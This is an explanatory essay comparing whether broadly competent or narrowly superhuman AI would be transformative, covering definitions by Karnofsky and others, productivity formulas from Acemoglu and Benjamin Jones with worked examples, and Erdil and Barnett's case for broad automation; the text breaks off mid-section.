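# Which AI would be transformative: one moderately good at most work, or one superhuman at a few critical tasks?

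## What "transformative" means, and the two ways an AI could qualify

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes human society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition covers any kind of system that has this effect, and researchers, economists and forecasters disagree about which kind would. Some expect the change to come from AI that does most kinds of work moderately well. Others expect it to come from AI that does a few critical tasks, especially scientific research, far better than any person can.

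An AI with a broad profile performs moderately well across most economically important tasks. One example would be an AI office worker that answers letters, keeps accounts, fills in forms and writes passable reports, with about as many mistakes as an average clerk. Companies could rent as many copies as they liked, so millions would soon be at work. An AI with a narrow profile is superhuman at a small set of critical tasks but has little ability elsewhere, like a system that designs computer chips better than any team of engineers and can do nothing else.

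It is not obvious which would have the larger effect. The AI office worker would affect nearly every firm from the start. The AI chip designer would work in a single industry, but much of the economy and every other AI system depend on that industry's products.

### The economic terms

Economists compare such systems by dividing work into tasks. A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and a job consists of many tasks. A waiter, for example, takes orders, carries plates, adds up bills and calms unhappy customers. Breadth is the share of the relevant tasks that an AI can take over at an acceptable cost. A household robot that can vacuum but can't iron, cook or make a bed has very little breadth, even if it vacuums well. Performance is how much an AI produces per dollar at a task, compared with a person. A dishwasher has high performance at cleaning plates because it uses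 only some water and electricity, and so cleans many times more plates per dollar than a paid person.

Tasks are complements when doing more of one is worth little without doing more of the others. A restaurant with five cooks and nobody to carry the plates will not serve more dinners by hiring a sixth cook. Carrying plates is the bottleneck, and it limits how many dinners the restaurant can serve, however fast the cooks work. Much of the dispute over which AI profile would be transformative depends on how far tasks in the wider economy are complements in this way.

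Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a bakery rearranges its kitchen and then bakes 110 loaves a day instead of 100, with the same staff and ovens, its total factor productivity has risen by ten per cent. Economists usually measure technical progress by the growth of this figure, because it leaves out growth that comes from adding workers or machines.

### Karnofsky's definition and its three routes

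The standard definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that was then about to make AI risk a priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a term for the AI developments that would matter most, regardless of how the systems worked. He chose it over "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can) and "superintelligence" because he wanted to include systems that lack many human abilities but might have their impact by outperforming people in a fairly small number of domains.

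The bar for "transformative" is very high. His colleague Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people misunderstood the phrase, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar but usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the change around any other event in the record, including the Black Death, the two world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. An AI that changed office work only as much as the spreadsheet did would fall far short of this standard. Muehlhauser also distinguished between when the outcome is settled and when people feel it. He suggested that the eventual effect of the industrial revolution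 may have been almost certain by 1810, although most of it had yet to happen.

Since a comparison with the industrial revolution leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. An AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It could fulfil, without human help, all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing some other technology, and that technology goes on to be the main driver of a transition on the required scale.
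- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, or both.
- It is itself the driving technology, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

To qualify through wages, an AI must do many kinds of work, because no single kind earns anything like half of the world's wages. It only has to do that work about as well as people do, at about the same price. The imagined office worker would qualify this way, if it qualifies at all. Office work is a minority of the world's jobs but pays better than farm work or street trading, so such a system could plausibly come nearer to half of wages than to half of jobs.

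A narrow system could qualify through scientific research, which takes up only a few per cent of world output, or through AI-centred technology. Karnofsky's examples include an AI that accelerates some highly important areas of science while remaining limited in others, and an AI that makes surveillance far more effective by cutting the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data. He wrote that whether the surveillance AI counts would depend on how events unfolded.

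Whether an AI counts as "narrow" depends on what it is compared with. A team that develops a new kind of reactor reads papers, runs simulations, builds test rigs, negotiates with suppliers and works out why a pump keeps failing. An AI with *all* the necessary functions of such a team would be narrow relative to the whole economy but rather broad relative to the laboratory. The chip designer would fail this test, because people would still have to run the factories and test benches, but it might meet the looser definition if its chips set off a large enough change. Karnofsky noted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

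He also thought that an AI able to do most jobs would probably far surpass people in some domains, and so would tend to meet the other descriptions too. If he was right, part of the disagreement is about whether broad competence or superhuman ability at a few tasks arrives first.

### Three levels of effect

Some researchers thought "transformative" was too loose a word, because it was used for everything from surveillance to the automation of all labour. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) searched the history of technology for what large technological changes have in common. They concluded that such changes are practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo them with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. Trying to abolish electricity today, for example, would very likely kill a catastrophic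 number of people. They define three levels of change based on this irreversibility, how many parts of life a change affects, and how extreme it is.

Narrowly transformative AI could bring irreversible change mainly within one domain, such as education or warfare, as nuclear weapons did. AI that is simply transformative could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign of this would be a rise in productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI would do all this and also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

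Only the radical level matches Karnofsky's threshold. Calling AI transformative in the way electricity was is therefore a much smaller claim than calling it transformative in his sense.

These levels also measure the breadth of an AI's effect, which is different from the breadth of its abilities. The chip designer can do only one thing, but the cheap computing it makes possible might spread through hospitals, farms and schools. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that a single critical technology seems to have started each of the great revolutions, with plant domestication starting the agricultural revolution and steam power the industrial, although they add that historians disagree about how much of the industrial revolution to credit to steam. They think radical change is most likely to come from AI that can perform the majority of economically relevant tasks, and they note that many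 separate services could do this between them, so an AI with a broad profile could be a collection of narrow systems.

The scheme has no level for a change that is extreme within one domain, which matters for narrow systems. It considers how extreme a change is only at the top level, after the change has already proved broad. For pragmatic reasons, the paper concentrates on changes that are both broad and extreme. It places AI surveillance and drone swarms at the narrow level, but concedes that one might argue for a higher level if surveillance led to a lasting authoritarian order or drones to an unprecedented great-power war. Under Karnofsky's definition, those same technologies could belong in the highest class.

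### Performance against generality

The levels above classify AI by its effect on the world. *Position: Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), instead classifies AI by its capabilities, on a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. It measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so it would compare an AI's English writing only with that of adults fluent in English.

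| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
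| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. The group's assessment of language models dates from September 2023. Its September 2025 revision renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", and left the general column empty above the bottom level, so the table doesn't show where the models of late 2026 belong.

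The office worker would be a competent general AI, and the chip designer a superhuman narrow one. Morris and colleagues write that competent general AI may bring rapid societal change once someone achieves it. Superhuman narrow AI has existed for years, and nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution has followed. But most of the examples play board games, and better play has very little effect on the economy. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is a more serious case, but predicting structure is only one of many steps in biological research. A superhuman narrow AI could be transformative only if its task is critical, which the grid doesn't measure.

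Performance on the grid means skill, but to an economist it means output per dollar. An AI at the 50th percentile that costs a hundredth of a clerk's wage is only competent on the grid, yet it produces a hundred times as much per dollar as the clerk.

In one place the group does compare breadth and performance directly. They judge that people would be likely to use AI as a consultant once there is either an expert narrow system or an emerging general one, which is two levels lower. A consultant here is a system that takes on a substantial role when a person calls on it. They reason that general systems are uneven, so a weak one may still be good at particular tasks. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that breadth can make up for a fair amount of missing skill.

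Critics have mostly objected to the generality axis. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as one of four graded properties of AI agents, alongside autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the grid allows only "narrow" and "general", and proposed five degrees based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. Morris and colleagues had left open which tasks should count and what proportion of them a system must pass, though they guessed that it would be very high but probably not all.

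DeepMind's later work replaces the single level with a profile. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition, and propose measuring where an AI falls in the human distribution for each. They compare the AI with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, a group that is easier to beat than the grid's. They think a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings, while one below the median on even one is likely to struggle in some. They also warn that such tests cannot replace trials of an AI in actual work, which better predict economic impact. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses ten cognitive domains in much the same way and warns that a system can use its strengths to compensate for deep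 weaknesses, which observers may mistake for versatility.

Unevenness of this kind has acquired the name jaggedness, and Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, offer a formula for it. For each task *i*, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

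The method caps each value at a limit, such as 3, in either direction. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the capped values across all tasks. In the worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above human experts on a mathematics test and 1.02 below the human average on a test of visual reasoning, which gives a *J* of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, is 2.29 and 0.47 above the same baselines, so *J* falls to 0.91. With only two tasks, the example illustrates the method but doesn't prove anything about the models.

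Under the same formula, an imagined AI office worker exactly at the human average on ten tasks has a *J* of 0, and an imagined AI chip designer at +3 on one task and −3 on the other nine has a *J* of 1.8. A system at +3 on nine tasks and −3 on one also has a *J* of 1.8, though it would be a very different system to have in the world. The index measures how uneven a system is, and only the profile shows where its strengths lie.

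### The tenfold test

Forecasters need a definition they can attach a date to. On the podcast AXRP, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Annual growth would rise from about 2.8 per cent to about 32 per cent. After a decade, the economy would be sixteen times its original size instead of a third bigger. The economist Benjamin Jones also uses a factor of ten.

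Other economic criteria are much looser. *AGI*, an overview by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions definitions of AGI that require $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, the economy doubles in a little over seven years, which is extraordinary by historical standards but still far short of Cotra's threshold.

The wording of the tenfold test favours neither profile. Cotra's reference point was a "virtual human" that could do whatever a remote worker does, about as well and as cheaply. She judged that this would be enough to be transformative but was not quite necessary, since a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person overall, with superhuman ability in some things and gaps in others. She also thought it possible that a set of specialised models would together be transformative before any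 single model was.

GDP growth can miss enormous changes because GDP adds up what people pay for. If an AI discovered a cheap pill that prevented most cancers, people would gain years of life while spending on surgery and chemotherapy fell, and measured output might hardly change. A government with AI that reads every message and recognises every face might make organised opposition permanently impossible while the economy kept growing at two per cent a year. People might also hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer overrule them, and GDP would not show when that happened. None of this has to happen quickly. At one per cent growth a year, slower than today, the world economy would still be about four and a half times its present size after 150 years, which is ample time for power or control to change hands.

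History gives the objection some support. By the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, world output grew by a larger proportion between 1940 and 1965 than in the eighty years of the industrial revolution, yet few people would call the later period the greater transformation. It would also be hard to tell how much of a boom was due to better AI if cheap energy and freer trade arrived in the same decade.

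Cotra's own report allows that AI could be transformative without GDP behaving in this way, so the objection applies mainly to treating GDP as the whole definition. GDP is still a useful proxy because people can check it and economists can model it. For questions about health, political power or control, the older test of an irreversible change on the scale of the industrial revolution is better, even though no statistic can settle whether AI has met it.

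Which AI would be transformative depends partly on the definition. If the test is half of the world's wages, only a broad system or an equivalent collection of narrow ones can pass. If the test is tenfold growth, the chip designer might pass, provided that the rest of the economy has the complements needed to use its designs. If a lasting shift in power is enough, a narrow system could qualify even if growth doesn't change.

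## How breadth and performance are compared in one formula

A broad AI affects many tasks a little, and a narrow one affects a few tasks a lot. The simplest way to put both on one scale is to multiply the share of tasks an AI affects by the average saving it makes on them. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this rule to estimate what AI would add to total factor productivity over ten years:

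productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

A small improvement in one task raises total productivity in proportion to that task's share of GDP. If AI makes a tenth of the economy's work 20 per cent cheaper, total productivity rises by about 2 per cent. This rule is a version of Hulten's theorem.

### Two estimates from the same rule

Acemoglu estimated a gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied the rule from an earlier draft of his paper with different numbers and got a gain nearly ten times as large.

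| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Range that Aghion and Bunel consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Part of that work where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of the costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of tasks affected, and multiplying the next two gives the average cost saving. Acemoglu's figures give a 4.6 per cent share of tasks and an average saving of 15.4 per cent.

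Aghion and Bunel had a reason for each change. Studies that go through occupations task by task tend to find that AI could affect just under a fifth of the work, but Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require, put the figure for the United States at about 60 per cent. The 23 per cent comes from research by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, and is the share that was worth automating at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel expected computing costs to keep falling by 22 per cent a year, which would raise that share to about half within a decade. Acemoglu estimated the saving on labour by averaging two experiments, one with analysts and one with customer service staff. He left out a third, in which programmers became 56 per cent more productive, because he thought its task was too narrowly defined, but Aghion and Bunel included it.

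Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from breadth. Aghion and Bunel put the share of affected tasks at 30 per cent, more than six times Acemoglu's figure, while their average saving is only about one and a half times his.

### Why the rule can't settle the question

Under the product rule, breadth and performance are interchangeable, so doubling the share of the economy a system affects raises the gain as much as doubling the saving on each task. If the AI office worker saves 10 per cent on tasks that make up 30 per cent of the economy, the gain is 3 per cent. A narrow system that saves 75 per cent on tasks that make up 4 per cent of the economy produces the same gain.

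Breadth and performance are not fully interchangeable even under this rule, because no saving can exceed 100 per cent. An AI that works only on tasks making up 2 per cent of the economy can add at most 2 per cent, even if it does them instantly and at no cost.

The rule holds only for small changes, because it treats each task's share of the economy as fixed. If kneading makes up a tenth of a bakery's costs, a machine that makes kneading 10 per cent cheaper cuts the bakery's costs by 1 per cent, as the rule predicts. But once kneading costs almost nothing, making it cheaper still saves almost nothing, since the bakery still has to pay for flour, ovens and counter staff. In other businesses the share might grow instead. A printer whose presses became ten times cheaper to run might take on so much more printing that it spent more on running them than before. Over a large change, the gain depends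 on how much the tasks rely on one another, which the rule leaves out.

The rule could hardly show a transformation even if one happened. If AI could do every task and all labour became free, Acemoglu's labour share would still limit the gain to 57 per cent over ten years. That is less than six percentage points a year, while a tenfold rise in world growth would require an extra twenty-nine points a year.

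The formula also leaves out research. Both estimates concern AI that makes existing goods and services more cheaply. Aghion and Bunel point out that the boost to growth from this ends once every firm has adopted the technology, whereas AI that helps people find new ideas could raise growth permanently. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes this omission its main complaint. It argues that even a fairly mild shift towards computing-based research could double the growth rate of productivity, and that a paper about AI's effect on the whole economy should not dismiss the possibility in a sentence.

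### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a formula for research that works for large changes as well as small ones. Its three main inputs are the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and how badly a slow task holds up the rest. "Machines" here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI.

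The model begins with a research project made up of many tasks. Let *r* be the amount of each task that gets done. Progress depends on an average of these amounts:

progress = (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

The bottleneck parameter, θ (theta), determines which kind of average the formula takes. Suppose a project has two tasks, and a team gets 1 unit of one done and 100 units of the other. With θ = 1, progress is the ordinary average, 50.5. As θ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, 10. With θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean, just under 2. The lower θ is, the closer the result is to the smaller figure.

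School exams use the ordinary average, which lets a brilliant answer make up for a blank one. The harmonic mean limits how much strength at some tasks can make up for weakness at others, which suits cases like a rocket, which can't fly without an engine however good its guidance system is. In a talk that became the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones gave the extreme case of a team that becomes infinitely good at half of its tasks and stays at 1 on the other half. The harmonic mean is then only 2.

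Economists usually express θ as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − θ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Any negative θ gives an elasticity below one, which makes the tasks complements. Jones mostly uses θ = −1, an elasticity of one half, which he and a colleague had earlier estimated for the median scientific field.

The formula also includes the cost per unit of each task, which is the wage divided by output for a person and the price divided by output for a machine. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among tasks to make the most progress. When tasks are complements, it has to spend more on the expensive ones than on the cheap ones, because the expensive ones would otherwise limit overall progress.

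Jones solves this budgeting problem and finds that the laboratory's progress per dollar is:

[γ × (machine cost)^*b* + (1 − γ) × (human cost)^*b*]^(−1/*b*)

Here γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines do, and *b* is θ/(θ − 1). If machines differ in productivity, a suitable average can be used without changing the result.

With θ = −1, *b* is one half, and the formula is simple enough to do by hand. It takes the square root of each task's cost, averages the roots over all tasks, squares the average and divides 1 by the result. Research is faster when the average root is lower.

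In Jones's main example, machines do half of the research tasks and account for one third of the spending. One third is roughly the non-labour share of research spending in official statistics for the United States and other rich countries, although much of that share goes on buildings and materials. The figure of one half is an assumption. Together with θ = −1, these figures imply that machines already get four times as much done per dollar as people do. If a unit of work costs $1 from a person, it costs 25 cents from a machine. The square roots of these two costs are 1 and 0.5, and their average is 0.75.

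### The formula for a joint change

An AI can improve research by taking over tasks from people, by making machines more productive, or both. Tasks done by people contribute 0.5 to the average of 0.75, and tasks done by machines contribute 0.25. These shares, two thirds and one third, are the same as the shares of spending.

If people keep only some of their tasks, the human part shrinks in proportion. The machine part grows, because machines now do more tasks, but it also shrinks as each task becomes cheaper. Adding the two parts together and applying the power −1/*b* gives the formula for a joint change, which is Jones's Corollary 6:

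ϑ = [λ^(−*b*) × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ × *s* + ρ(1 − *s*)]^(−1/*b*)

- ϑ is the number of times faster research becomes on the same budget.
- λ (lambda) is the number of times more productive machines become, averaged over the tasks they do after the change.
- ρ (rho) is the fraction of their former tasks that people still do. If AI takes over 90 per cent of them, ρ is 0.1.
- γ is the share of all tasks that machines did before the change.
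- *s* is the share of spending that went to machines before the change.
- *b* is θ/(θ − 1), as before.

The formula represents breadth with ρ and performance with λ. The last term, ρ(1 − *s*), represents the tasks people still do and does not contain λ. When θ is negative, this term limits how much faster research can go, however good the machines become.

For small changes, this formula reduces to the product rule. With machines at a third of spending and no new automation, a 10 per cent rise in machine productivity speeds up research by 3.2 per cent, or about a third as much. For a thousandfold rise, the formula makes research 2.2 times as fast, whereas the same one-third response would predict ten times. Even infinite productivity would make research only 2.25 times as fast.

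### A narrow and a broad research AI

The figures below, which compare the two profiles, are calculated from Jones's formula and assumptions rather than measured.

A narrow research AI might take over only 10 per cent of the tasks people do, but make every machine task, old and new, infinitely productive. People would be left with 45 per cent of all tasks, at $1 per unit, and the rest would be free. The average square root of unit cost would fall from 0.75 to 0.45, so research would go (0.75/0.45)², or about 2.8, times as fast.

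A broad research AI automates 90 per cent of people's tasks without making machines more productive. People now do 5 per cent of all tasks, and machines do the other 95 per cent at 25 cents a unit. The average square root of unit cost, in dollars, is 0.525, and research goes about 2.0 times as fast.

The narrow profile speeds up research more, then, but only because it has been given infinite productivity. If the broad AI also makes machines about 1.4 times as productive, lowering the cost of a machine task from 25 cents to just under 18, the two speedups are equal, and any further improvement makes the broad profile's larger. At twice the original productivity, the broad profile speeds up research by a factor of 3.8, more than the narrow profile can at any level of skill.

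This comparison also favors the narrow AI by assuming that centrifuges and particle accelerators become infinitely productive too. Jones separately considers AI that improves only half of the machine tasks and takes over no new tasks from people. Even with infinite productivity at those tasks, research goes only 1.44 times as fast.

A system like the AI chip designer is narrower still. Suppose it takes over a tenth of people's tasks and does them at no cost, but leaves existing machines unchanged. The average root falls only from 0.75 to 0.70, and research goes about 15 per cent faster.

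The comparison is also generous to the broad AI, because "machine productivity unchanged" means that it does its new tasks for a quarter of what people cost. It may be no more skilled than an average researcher, but its performance in the economic sense is already high. If it cost as much per unit of work as the people it replaced, it would add nothing. Jones and Tonetti (Charles Jones, not Benjamin) find the same for automation in general. A firm that switches to machines when costs are equal gains nothing from the switch itself, and benefits only as the machines improve faster than people.

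The broad AI doesn't need a large advantage, though. Suppose it replaces people in 90 per cent of their tasks but doesn't replace existing machines. To match the 15 per cent gain from the free but narrow system, it has to get only about 27 per cent more done per dollar than people do.

### How much breadth a tenfold rise needs

Jones applies the tenfold standard for transformative AI to progress in a single field. Research that goes two or three times as fast would still fall well short of that standard, but it would matter a great deal. He calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent, people would be about fifty times richer after 150 years, compared with less than fifteen times richer at 1.8 per cent.

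Setting ϑ to 10 shows how much more productive machines must become, at each level of automation, for a tenfold rise. Jones plots this as a curve for θ = −1 and for a milder bottleneck of θ = −½. The table gives points calculated from his formula, again assuming that machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending.

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Rise in machine productivity needed, θ = −1 | Rise needed, θ = −½ |
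|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 times | 3.0 times |
| 80% | 11 times | 6.0 times |
| 60% | 116 times | 20 times |
| 50% | impossible | 56 times |
| 40% | impossible | 385 times |

With θ = −1, a tenfold rise is out of reach until AI takes over about 53 per cent of people's tasks, however good it is at them. Just above that point the productivity needed is enormous, but it falls quickly. An AI that goes from 60 to 80 per cent of the tasks can manage with less than a tenth of the productivity. (Jones rounds these two requirements to 100 and 10.)

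The milder bottleneck lowers the threshold to about 30 per cent. It also raises the ceiling of the narrow AI in the earlier comparison from 2.8 times to 4.6, so the broad AI would need machines to be about 1.7 times as productive to match it, instead of 1.4. A research field with θ = −½ still has serious bottlenecks, so the results depend a good deal on exactly how strong the bottleneck is.

Jones uses the curve to examine a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Millions of these geniuses would work at ten to a hundred times human speed. They would not produce a tenfold acceleration if θ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer. If they could take over 90 per cent of those tasks, and all machine tasks became infinitely productive, the ceiling would be 225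 times. If they could take over only 25 per cent, the ceiling would be 4 times.

In this model, superhuman skill is therefore of limited value until an AI can already do a wide range of tasks, after which it becomes extremely valuable. On these assumptions, an AI can speed up research tenfold only if it can do most of what researchers do, and do it far more cheaply.

### When tasks are substitutes

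All of this depends on θ being negative, but some tasks are alternatives to one another rather than parts of a whole. A company looking for a new antibiotic might screen soil bacteria or design molecules on a computer, and if one method becomes much better, the company can stop using the other.

Jones considers only negative values of θ, but the same algebra works for values between 0 and 1. With θ = ½, the elasticity of substitution is 2 and *b* is −1. Progress per dollar is then the ordinary average of what each task yields per dollar, so one very high figure can raise the whole average.

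The starting point also has to change, because when tasks are substitutes, spending shifts towards the cheaper ones. Machines that do half of the tasks and are better value than people will therefore receive more than half of the spending. If they receive two thirds, they must get twice as much done per dollar as people, so the average yield is 1.5.

If the narrow AI takes over 10 per cent of people's tasks and makes machines a thousand times as productive, machines do 55 per cent of the tasks at a yield of 2,000 and people do the other 45 per cent at a yield of 1. The average yield is about 1,100, so research goes about 734 times as fast. The broad AI, which takes over 90 per cent of people's tasks and makes machines 1.4 times as productive, makes research go 1.8 times as fast.

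| Profile | Complements: θ = −1, machines at one third of spending | Substitutes: θ = ½, machines at two thirds of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: takes 10% of people's tasks, machines 1,000 times as productive | 2.7 times | 734 times |
| Broad: takes 90% of people's tasks, machines 1.4 times as productive | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

When tasks are substitutes, the broad AI would have to make machines about 579 times as productive to match the narrow one. If machines start with the same fourfold advantage as in the earlier example, the narrow AI still speeds up research about 880 times and the broad one about 2.1 times, so the different starting point does not cause the reversal.

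The formula therefore favours breadth only when tasks depend on one another, and favours peak performance when one task can replace another. Someone who expects a superhuman AI to transform a field by doing a few tasks must believe either that the field can do without the other tasks or that the AI would soon learn to do them too.

### What the model leaves out

The model also can barely represent a critical task. Jones assumes, for simplicity, that people are equally productive at everything they do in research, so it makes no difference which tenth of their work AI takes over. In real research, one step may hold up a project for years while the rest take weeks.

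This assumption can determine which AI ranks higher. In the earlier example with θ = −1, suppose that a tenth of people's tasks are so difficult that they cost $100 per unit instead of $1. A narrow AI that makes only these tasks free speeds up research about 2.9 times. A broad AI that makes all of people's other tasks free speeds it up about 2.6 times. So even where tasks are complements, a narrow AI can speed up research more, provided that it removes the worst bottleneck. The difficult tasks are only 5 per cent of all tasks but would have taken up 42 per cent of the laboratory's budget before the AI arrived, so spending is a better guide to which tasks are critical than the number of tasks.

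The model also takes wages and the price of machines as given. That is reasonable while AI affects only research, which is about 3 per cent of the economy. If AI transformed many industries at once, wages and the price of computing would change, and so would the costs in the formula.

The list of tasks is fixed too. New instruments often create new work for people. A telescope, for example, can produce more images than astronomers have time to interpret. AI could likewise propose thousands of new materials that somebody has to make and test. An AI that took over 80 per cent of current research tasks might then be able to do a smaller share of future ones.

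The results describe the immediate effect of improving an AI. Whether the acceleration lasts depends on whether discoveries make further discoveries easier or harder. Jones cites evidence that in economic growth and in computer chips, it takes more and more research to keep improving at the same percentage rate. If that continues, an initial tenfold speedup in research will raise the long-run growth rate less than tenfold.

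The formula applies to one field of research at a time. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so a very capable AI might take over almost every task. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments, so the same AI could have a much smaller effect there. Even a tenfold acceleration in several fields need not make the economy's productivity grow ten times as fast, because industries that improve slowly can limit overall growth.

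## The case for moderate competence across most work

Most people work in ordinary jobs such as selling, driving, nursing, cleaning and keeping accounts. Research takes up only a few per cent of the economy, so even a tenfold speedup in research would leave most jobs unchanged until the discoveries reached them. Those who expect broad competence to matter more argue that an AI of average ability would raise output more, and sooner, by taking over ordinary jobs.

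Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this case in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Epoch AI. They were responding to the heads of the leading AI companies, who tend to describe AI's benefits in terms of cured diseases and cheap energy. Erdil and Barnett agree that an AI that did all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they deny that research would be the most valuable use of such an AI.

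### Research and labour in the growth figures

US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. In official statistics, research by private firms accounts for 0.2 percentage points of this. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, which costs much less but seems to bring larger benefits to outsiders. Together, they account for about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving each worker more capital, such as machines, buildings and computers. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and firms copying one another's methods. On these figures, doubling the contribution of research would raise growth only from 1.9 to 2.3 per cent a year.

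The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research. That ratio matches Erdil and Barnett's estimate that extra capital has contributed about five times as much to growth as private research has. They take the match as a sign that their estimate is roughly right, because investors should put more money where it brings more growth.

The labour elasticity of output, which is the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1 per cent, is about 0.6 in the United States. Erdil and Barnett put the equivalent figure for research at about a fifth of that, or 0.12. If AI doubled the amount of labour and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 52 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent if it doubled research instead.

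The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett's rule of thumb is that AI creates the most value by automating whatever the economy pays most for. A company that sells AI workers has a much bigger market in ordinary jobs than in research, and its customers keep more of the benefit. A firm that halves its bookkeeping costs keeps the saving, but if it invents a better battery, its rivals may soon copy it.

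These figures favour ordinary work when AI labour is plentiful, but they can favour research when it is scarce. Enough AI workers to double the research workforce would enlarge the whole workforce by only about 5 per cent. By Erdil and Barnett's elasticities, those workers would eventually raise output by up to 9 per cent if they did research, but by only 3 per cent if they did ordinary jobs. But research can use only so many extra workers before they start to duplicate one another's efforts, so if AI labour becomes as plentiful as Erdil and Barnett expect, most of it will end up in other jobs.

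### From more output to faster growth

A one-time rise in output would not meet the tenfold test, which requires growth to speed up. Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could speed up growth because a richer economy could invest in still more AI workers.

A bakery chain that keeps buying ovens without hiring bakers soon has idle ovens. If it could buy AI bakers too, the profits from each new bakery would help pay for the next. Doubling an economy's machines and buildings while labour stays the same raises output by about a third. Doubling labour as well doubles output, and could more than double it, because a larger economy gains more practical experience, which makes it more productive. Growth would then accelerate as the economy expanded, perhaps to ten times its present rate or more.

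The bakers in this example work with their hands. An AI that can work only at a computer leaves a lot of labour as hard to multiply as it is now, so the argument is much stronger for AI that comes with capable robots.

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over one kind of job after another for years, with several waves of job losses changing public opinion before growth becomes explosive. They doubt that AI could speed up its own development for long, and they expect it to master most ordinary jobs before it can do everything a scientist does. They therefore advise AI companies to build systems that can browse the web, use office software and handle routine white-collar tasks, which they think will earn more than a Nobel-level assistant for biologists.

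### Objections, and Barnett's reply

Critics say this accounting misses much of what research contributes. Firms spend on research according to what they can earn from it, which may be far less than it is worth to everyone, because discoveries often benefit people who paid nothing towards them. Erdil and Barnett anticipated this objection. They argue that even if research explains *all* growth in total factor productivity, as an influential study by Bloom and colleagues assumes, the elasticity for research is about 0.3, half the figure for labour.

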